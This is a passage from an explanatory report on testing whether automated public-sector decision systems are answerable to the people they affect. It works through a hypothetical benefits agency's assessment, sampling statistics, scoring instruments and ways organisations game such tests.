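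Software can also do some of the checking. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies which controls are missing. It catches some evasive answers. For example, it can count a "yes" as a gap if the accompanying note says the feature is on the "roadmap".

The tool was tested on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that falls when a tool misses real gaps or reports false ones. Finding 32 of the 37 gaps and reporting eight that weren't there would give about that score. The best alternative method scored 0.533. The tool's result is good for a first pass, especially for an organisation that can't afford a consultant, but nine systems are too few to show how it would do on others.

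The tool got a perfect score on log retention, where it only has to compare the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum. Ruth's agency would pass that check by answering "six months", even though that is too short for her appeal and the tool can't check whether the answer is true. Driouich and colleagues acknowledge that assessors can evaluate some controls, such as a screen that lets staff step in, only while the system is running or under test. An assessor can use a questionnaire to decide where to start, then test the answers that matter most to the people affected.

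### Matching duties with tests

The table pairs each of six legal duties, five from EU law and one from New York, with a test that covers the questions compliance leaves open.

| Duty | What compliance shows | What it leaves untested | Test that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | The system records events and the organisation keeps them for the required time | Whether anyone can explain one person's decision from them | An outsider reconstructs past decisions chosen at random, using only the records |
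| Monitor the system after sale | The provider has a plan and collects data | Whether anyone would notice harm to a small group | Plant a fault in a safe copy and time how long staff take to find it |
| Provide human oversight | Trained people have the authority to step in | Whether they change a decision when they should | File test cases, some of which deserve to win and some to lose |
| Explain decisions | The organisation sent an explanation | Whether the person can use it to find a mistake | Ask an adviser to name the disputed fact from the explanation alone |
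| Correct a system that breaks the rules | The provider fixed or withdrew it | Whether the people already harmed got anything, and whether the fault comes back | Search for others with the same fault, and rerun old complaints on each new version |
| Publish a yearly bias audit (New York) | An auditor calculated the ratios and the employer posted them | Whether a rejected candidate can learn how the tool affected her | Ask rejected candidates to find out whether software scored them |

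An organisation doesn't need to run all six at once. If it has never had a complaint about an automated decision, the third row is a sensible place to start.

### What the tests and the law give each other

Test results can improve documents that an organisation has to write anyway. Before a public body in the EU first uses a high-risk system, it must describe its arrangements for complaints. It could report, for example, that its review team restored the payment in eight of ten test cases that deserved to win, and took 19 days on average. This would be far more informative than writing only that claimants may contact the team. The Act also defines a provider's monitoring as a way to spot any need for immediate corrective action. If staff fail to notice a planted fault for 60 days, the monitoring plan needs to change.

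Test results can help either side in court. A company that says its reviewers exercise real judgement could show how often they overturned wrong decisions. If they never did, a claimant's lawyer could use the results to dispute the company's claim.

An organisation can refuse a voluntary test. It can also offer the assessor its best system, withhold records, or end the contract when she finds something. In New York, what assessors could learn depended on their legal powers. The Cornell students could only search websites, so they couldn't tell whether a missing audit broke the law. The Comptroller's staff could compare the department's reviews with their own because auditing public bodies is their job.

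The AI Act gives similar help to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators. Under Article 77, they can get documentation about high-risk systems through the national authority that supervises AI. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask that authority to organise technical testing of the system. An equality body that suspected that Ruth's score was unfair to some ethnic groups could therefore ask for matched test claims. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in what the body receives, so Ruth might see little of it.

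If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it can also set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling the system. An assessor without legal backing can only recommend that the agency change its matching rule.

### When a candid assessment becomes evidence

An honest assessment can expose the organisation that pays for it to expensive legal claims. If the agency learns that 212 claimants lost their payments because of false matches, those claimants' lawyers will want the report.

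Fear of liability probably explains some of the missing audits in New York. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour from liability for what a required audit reveals. At one violation a day, an employer can pay at most $547,500 a year for ignoring Local Law 144. If it thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, the expected cost is at most about $27,000. A discrimination lawsuit based on its own published figures could cost far more. Idaho's officials faced a similar problem when they received legal advice to stop testing their budget tool during a lawsuit over it.

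As a partial solution, the law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits, carried out with outside counsel so that the discussion may stay confidential. The argument for such protection is that people look harder for faults when the search can't be used against them, and that faults stay in the system if nobody looks for them.

The case against it is that the people harmed may need the same report to prove what happened, and that an organisation could send every awkward question through its lawyers to keep the answers from everyone else. Confidentiality between lawyer and client doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, but people are unlikely to ask for facts about a fault they don't know exists. Even the families in the Tesla case, who knew about the record they wanted, spent years trying to get it.

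US fair-lending law has a compromise that could work for AI. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in mystery shoppers, can keep the results out of court only if it corrects the problems it finds, including for any real applicants whose rights it probably violated. The protection doesn't cover ordinary loan files, and the lender loses it if it uses the test results to defend itself.

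Under a similar rule, the agency could keep the assessor's report confidential, but the 212 claimants would each get their money, an explanation and their own records. If the agency did nothing about the report's findings, it would lose the protection. That seems better than a general safe harbour, which would reward the agency for testing even if it never paid anyone back. The public would still know less about how the agency performs, so a regulator should at least see the results.

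Staff may also reveal an assessment that their employer has suppressed. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. A caseworker who reports that reviewers never lift a suspension may be describing a failure that doesn't breach the Act, and the protection might then not cover her.

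## How is an assessment carried out, and how far can its result be trusted?

Suppose Ruth's agency commissions an answerability assessment of its risk score after she wins her appeal. Because of her case, the agency now keeps old versions of the model and has written down why it uses 80 as the threshold. It has also moved its complaints procedure online to save money. The figures in this example are invented.

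### One complete assessment

The assessor first sets the scope, which is how the agency has used the score to suspend claims over the past twelve months, from the employment feed to the payment. The agency suspended 12,000 claims in that time. She leaves out the agency's website chatbot and the tribunal's procedures, and lists both exclusions on the first page of her report so that nobody mistakes the report for a verdict on the whole agency.

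Her list of roles includes claimants, the people who live with them, people whose jobs appear on a stranger's file, caseworkers and tribunal members. Eight people who have lost payments and two welfare advisers help her cut a long list of questions to twelve. One claimant adds the question of whether the agency tells landlords about a suspension, which nobody at the agency had thought of.

Before testing begins, the agency signs a list of what the assessor may do. She may read the logs, use a safe copy of the system, contact claimants and publish her findings. The provider agrees to rerun claims on old versions of the model. The company that supplies the employment feed refuses to explain how it matches names, so she can't answer one of the twelve questions and marks it "no access" instead of passing or failing it.

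She also has the pass marks set in advance, because it is tempting to decide that 39 out of 60 is good enough once that is the result.

| Part | Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | An outsider reconstructs 60 random suspensions | All 60 | 60 | Pass |
| Records | The same for 60 people who had claimed on paper | All 60 | 39 | Fail |
| Monitoring | Staff notice five planted faults, each within 14 days | All 5 | 4 | Fail |
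| Review | 20 suspended test claimants file a challenge | 18 | 0 | Fail |
| Review | Reviewers decide the same 20 cases correctly | 18 | 19 | Pass |
| Revision | The agency made a dated change, or recorded a reason for making none, after 20 upheld complaints with a shared cause | 18 | 19 | Pass |
| Revision | The current version gets 30 old complaints right | All 30 | 30 | Pass |

Nobody could file a challenge because the online form requires an account, and the agency locks a claimant's account when it suspends the claim. To find out what reviewers would have done, the assessor had a manager enter the 20 cases by hand. Twelve deserved to win because their files contained a false entry, and the reviewers made one mistake across the 20 cases.

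A few real appeals reach reviewers, mostly from people whose adviser knows the agency's postal address. Reviewers overturn 85 per cent of the suspensions challenged in these appeals, and managers had taken this as proof that the appeals procedure worked.

The assessor concludes that the system is not answerable to most of the people whose payments it stops, because they can't get anyone to look at a mistake. She adds that the agency could fix this quickly, since its reviewers are good and most of its records are complete. Each finding has an owner and will be retested.

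| Finding | What the agency has to do | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended claimants can't file | Accept challenges without an account, and write to everyone it has suspended since the form went online | Head of claims review | After 1 month |
| Records of paper claims are incomplete | Store the scanned form with the log | Head of records | After 3 months, on 60 new claims |
| Staff took 23 days to notice false job matches | Count weak matches every day | Head of payments | Within 6 months, on a date staff don't know |
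| Nobody can explain how the feed matches names | Get the rule from the supplier, or change supplier | Head of purchasing | Before the contract is renewed |

The report is dated 1 March and expires a year later, when the agency is due for a full retest. It expires sooner if the agency changes the threshold or the complaints form, or if the provider changes the model.

### What 60 good records prove

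All 60 randomly chosen suspensions passed the records test, but the agency suspended 12,000 claims, and some of the others may still be impossible to explain. Suppose one in twenty was. The chance of drawing 60 in a row that happened to be fine would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. Higher failure rates would make such a run even less likely, so 5 per cent is roughly the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. When a sample of more than about 30 contains no failures, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

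upper bound ≈ 3 / sample size

| Random records checked, with no failures | The failure rate could still be | Suspensions nobody could explain, out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,200 |
| 60 | 5% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 120 |

Even with a perfect result on 60 records, there could therefore be up to 600 people a year whose suspension nobody can explain. If one of the 60 had failed, the upper bound would have been about 8 per cent.

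Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much here, because an outsider who fills gaps in the records with sensible guesses will report no failures, however large the sample is. The rule also fails if the agency chose the 60 cases, because it only works for random samples.

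Small groups need separate samples. About 3 per cent of suspended claimants had applied on paper, so a random sample of 60 will contain about two of them on average, and has a 16 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains two and both records are fine, the failure rate for paper claims could still be as high as 78 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. To get the same 5 per cent bound for paper claims, the assessor needs a sample of 60 paper claims.

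The assessor sampled 60 paper claims and found 21 that nobody could reconstruct, because staff had typed the forms into the system and filed the originals elsewhere. The true failure rate for paper claims is probably between 24 and 48 per cent. Such cases make up about 1 per cent of all suspensions, so the main sample would more likely than not have missed the problem.

She can't draw 60 cases for every group, so it makes sense to choose groups whose claims take a different route through the agency, or who complain unusually often or rarely. Some groups are small enough to check completely. If only 25 suspended claimants used a sign-language interpreter last year, she should look at all 25, which leaves no sampling error for that year.

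### Why the results should not be averaged

The agency's seven results are 100%, 65%, 80%, 0%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their average, 76%, is misleading because it suggests a decent system with a few minor flaws, while a claimant whose payment has stopped needs every part to work. Full logs, for example, don't help her if she can't get anyone to open them.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted average of this kind, the Contestability Assessment Score. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. For each property, it divides the points it got by the maximum and multiplies by a weight. It then adds up the results to get a score between 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

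| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
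| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

Patients at this hospital have no formal way to appeal, and only clinicians can challenge a result, yet the system scores more than half the available marks. A system that nobody could contest would lose only 0.12 for openness and 0.07 for ease, so it could still score 0.81 if it did perfectly on everything else.

The same paper's formal definition of contestability is better than its questionnaire score because it includes the success rate of whichever group succeeds least often, which the score leaves out. A complaints route that failed one group would therefore lower the result under the formal definition.

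*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes an assessment that grades a system by its weakest part. The assessor rates each topic from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), once for the organisation's process and once for the outcome. The lowest rating in a stage, such as deployment and monitoring, determines the grade for that stage, and the lowest stage grade becomes the grade for the whole system. If even one topic can't be rated because the assessor lacks access, the whole system gets the bottom grade, "inadequate access".

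That last rule means an organisation gains nothing by withholding an embarrassing document. Applied strictly, the rule would also give Ruth's agency the bottom grade because its data supplier refused to answer a question. The grade seems harsh, but the agency chose the supplier and can choose another.

Grading a system by its weakest part works only if the ratings are demanding enough. In Kim and colleagues' rubric, a complaints mechanism that the public doesn't know about can get a 2 for outcomes. If no other rating is lower, the system can still get the second-best overall grade, which stands for "adequate compliance with baseline expert expectations", even though a complaints mechanism hardly helps people who don't know it exists.

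An agency with one failure can also get the same single grade as an agency with seven, so the assessor should publish the whole table and put the weakest result at the top.

### Who has tried the existing instruments

Earlier instruments mostly checked whether an organisation had certain procedures. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They arrived at eleven process metrics for accountability, most of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation has a governance committee, trains its staff and keeps logs.

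Only two of the eleven concern redress. One is a way to report incidents, and the other is built-in redundancy, or backup components. Ruth's agency could probably tick both with its online form and a spare server. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) adds questions about how people can contest a decision and who reviews it, and notes that most frameworks don't explicitly cover contestability.

| Instrument | How it reaches a result | Trials reported |
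|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly yes or no on eleven metrics | None |
| Moreira and colleagues | Weighted average of eight properties | The researchers scored three example systems themselves |
| Kim and colleagues | Weakest part | Interviews with 11 people about two real systems, and comments from six experts |

The framework by Kim and colleagues has the best evidence behind it, though there isn't much. Two members of the research team tried it on a large company's already retired tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed leaders, designers, developers and deployers at both organizations, as well as users of the housing tool.

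The interviews did uncover problems. The company had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects, and the housing tool had been through three development teams.

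After a ten-minute presentation, the experts mostly thought the framework was complete and easy to learn. Some worried that two assessors might judge the same system differently. One found it too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A third could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

Kim and colleagues didn't interview anyone affected by either tool. They also didn't collect data, performance figures or documents, so they tried out only the half of the rubric that covers how an organisation works. They call the evidence exploratory and say that a real test would follow organisations for years, comparing those that use the framework with those that don't.

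The evidence for the contestability score is weaker. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective judgements, and the paper's arithmetic needs checking. In the credit-scoring example, the eight contributions add up to 0.513, but the paper gives the total as 0.44.

None of these trials establishes that affected people got better answers as a result. That isn't unusual for the field. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

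### Who sets the pass mark

Requiring all 60 sampled records to be good means accepting that up to 5 per cent of all records may be bad. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and this can't be settled statistically. The agency has an interest in a low pass mark because better records cost money. The assessor has no authority to decide how much risk claimants should bear.

Kim and colleagues based their standards on earlier research and their own experience of building systems. That is a reasonable way to start, but under a standard based on common practice, every benefits agency in the country would pass if they all ignored their complaints.

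The people affected often know best how much harm a failure does. Suppose the agency proposes that reviewers decide challenges within 28 days, and a claimant explains that her landlord began eviction proceedings after 14. Given her evidence, the agency has to either set a much shorter deadline or keep paying people until a reviewer has decided.

A workable arrangement would start from any legal minimum. The agency and a panel of affected people would each propose pass marks above it, and if they couldn't agree, a regulator or another forum would decide and publish its reasons. The pass marks have to be settled before the tests. The agency should pay panel members for their time. The panel should include people who lost their challenges and people who never made one, since claimants who belong to an organised group may have had an easier time than most.

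One user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the framework's interview questions "at all". The sensible response is to ask them questions they can answer, such as what they did on the day the letter came, instead of asking them to comment on "problem formulation".

The panel shouldn't get everything it asks for. Reconstructing 300 records instead of 60 takes five times as long, and the agency might help more claimants by spending the extra hours on reviews. It could reasonably accept a looser bound for a late letter than for a lost payment.

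### Who should carry out the assessment

| Assessor | Access | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own staff | Everything, at any time | They work for the people they assess |
| A firm the agency pays | Whatever the contract allows | It may want the next contract |
| A regulator or state auditor | Whatever the law allows | Political pressure |
| A researcher, journalist or claimants' group | Public information, and whatever people volunteer | They may have a cause or a story to promote |

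Internal assessors have the best access but the least credibility. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't see internal audits as independent, partly because every organisation does them differently. They also point out that an external audit after deployment may come too late to prevent some of the harm, and only internal staff can realistically rerun old complaints before every update. An agency therefore needs internal staff to test all year and an outsider to check their work.

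An outside assessor who is paid for the work is only partly independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that develop the most advanced models, warns that auditors may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Many of the experts qualified to do these audits also own shares in those companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. To make the assessor of a benefits agency more independent, a regulator could choose her, the agency could pay her whole fee in advance, and the contract could let her publish without the agency's approval.

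A university centre sponsored by PwC, a large accounting firm that sells assurance services, funded Kim and colleagues' research on assessment. The funding, which they disclose, doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is another reason to want trials run by someone else.

An outsider can test a lot without the agency's cooperation. She can ask suspended claimants to show her their letters, and see whether a welfare adviser can identify the disputed fact from each one. With the claimants' consent, she can help them request their data and file challenges, and she can time the replies. She can also read published tribunal decisions and look for recurring faults. But she can't plant a fault, rerun the score, test what reviewers have the power to change, or draw a random sample of suspensions.

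An outside assessor without a random sample can prove that part of a system fails, but can rarely prove that it works. If 30 volunteers all got good explanations, she can't conclude that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. But if a single suspended claimant can't open the complaints form, that proves the form fails for that claimant.

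### Gaming the tests

Once managers know how an assessor measures their agency, they can improve the measurements without improving much else. Suppose 40 people a month complain that the agency stopped their payments because of jobs that aren't theirs, and it restores 16 of those payments, a reversal rate of 40 per cent. If managers respond to a critical report by telling staff to restore every payment as soon as someone complains, the reversal rate rises to 100 per cent.

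Those 40 people are better off, but the feed also records false jobs for another 110 people a month who never complain. They still lose their money because nobody has changed the matching rule. The tribunal also stops hearing about the fault, since claimants who have their money back don't need to appeal. Robodebt officials handled Madeleine Masterton's debt in much the same way.

To detect this, the assessor can count wrongful suspensions in a random sample of all suspensions. That count stays at about 150 a month however generously the agency treats people who complain. She can also ask when the agency changed the rule.

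| What the agency does | What looks better | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for one more document and restarts the clock | Average time to a decision | Time it from the first contact to the day the money arrives |
| Spots the test claimants, because their accounts all date from the same week, and sends them to its best reviewer | Results of test cases | Create the accounts gradually, months ahead, and follow some real cases as well |
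| Puts extra staff on monitoring for the month of the assessment | Time to notice a fault | Spread the planted faults over the year |
| Repairs the 21 bad paper records and no others | The retest | Draw a new sample |
| Stops the payments of difficult cases by hand, outside the system | Everything | Compare the log with the bank's list of missed payments |

Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assessments for "performative compliance", and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would make those organisations more accountable. Publication would probably encourage real improvements, but it would also increase the reward for cheating. To limit cheating, the assessor can publish the pass marks but keep the test cases secret, and she should replace some of the tests every year.

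### What an assessment can't show

Even if the agency repairs everything and passes the retest, its score might be wrong about many people, because a system can make many mistakes and still be answerable for all of them. The retest also can't show that the assessment caused the improvement, since the agency might have unlocked the accounts anyway after enough complaints.

No test covers faults that nobody thought of, or people who never claimed a benefit because they had heard how claimants are treated. The result also describes only one version of the system in one period. Even the 95 per cent upper bounds can be wrong, because an assessor will occasionally draw 60 records with no failures from an agency whose true failure rate is above 5 per cent.

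An assessment of this kind also cannot settle whether the system should exist. The agency could explain every suspension within a day and correct every mistake within a week, and still be wrong to stop people's rent money before anyone has looked at their case. Kim and colleagues' framework comes closer to answering this question because its earliest stage covers whether using AI is better than what the organisation did before, and what alternatives it considered, though someone still has to decide whose benefit counts.

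Managers may use a good result to defend a system that people object to for other reasons. The assessor can reduce this risk by reporting how many people wrongly lose their payments and how long they wait, alongside how much fraud the score detects. Legislators and the public should decide whether the fraud justifies the suspensions, and they may reasonably decide that it doesn't, even if the agency passes every test.
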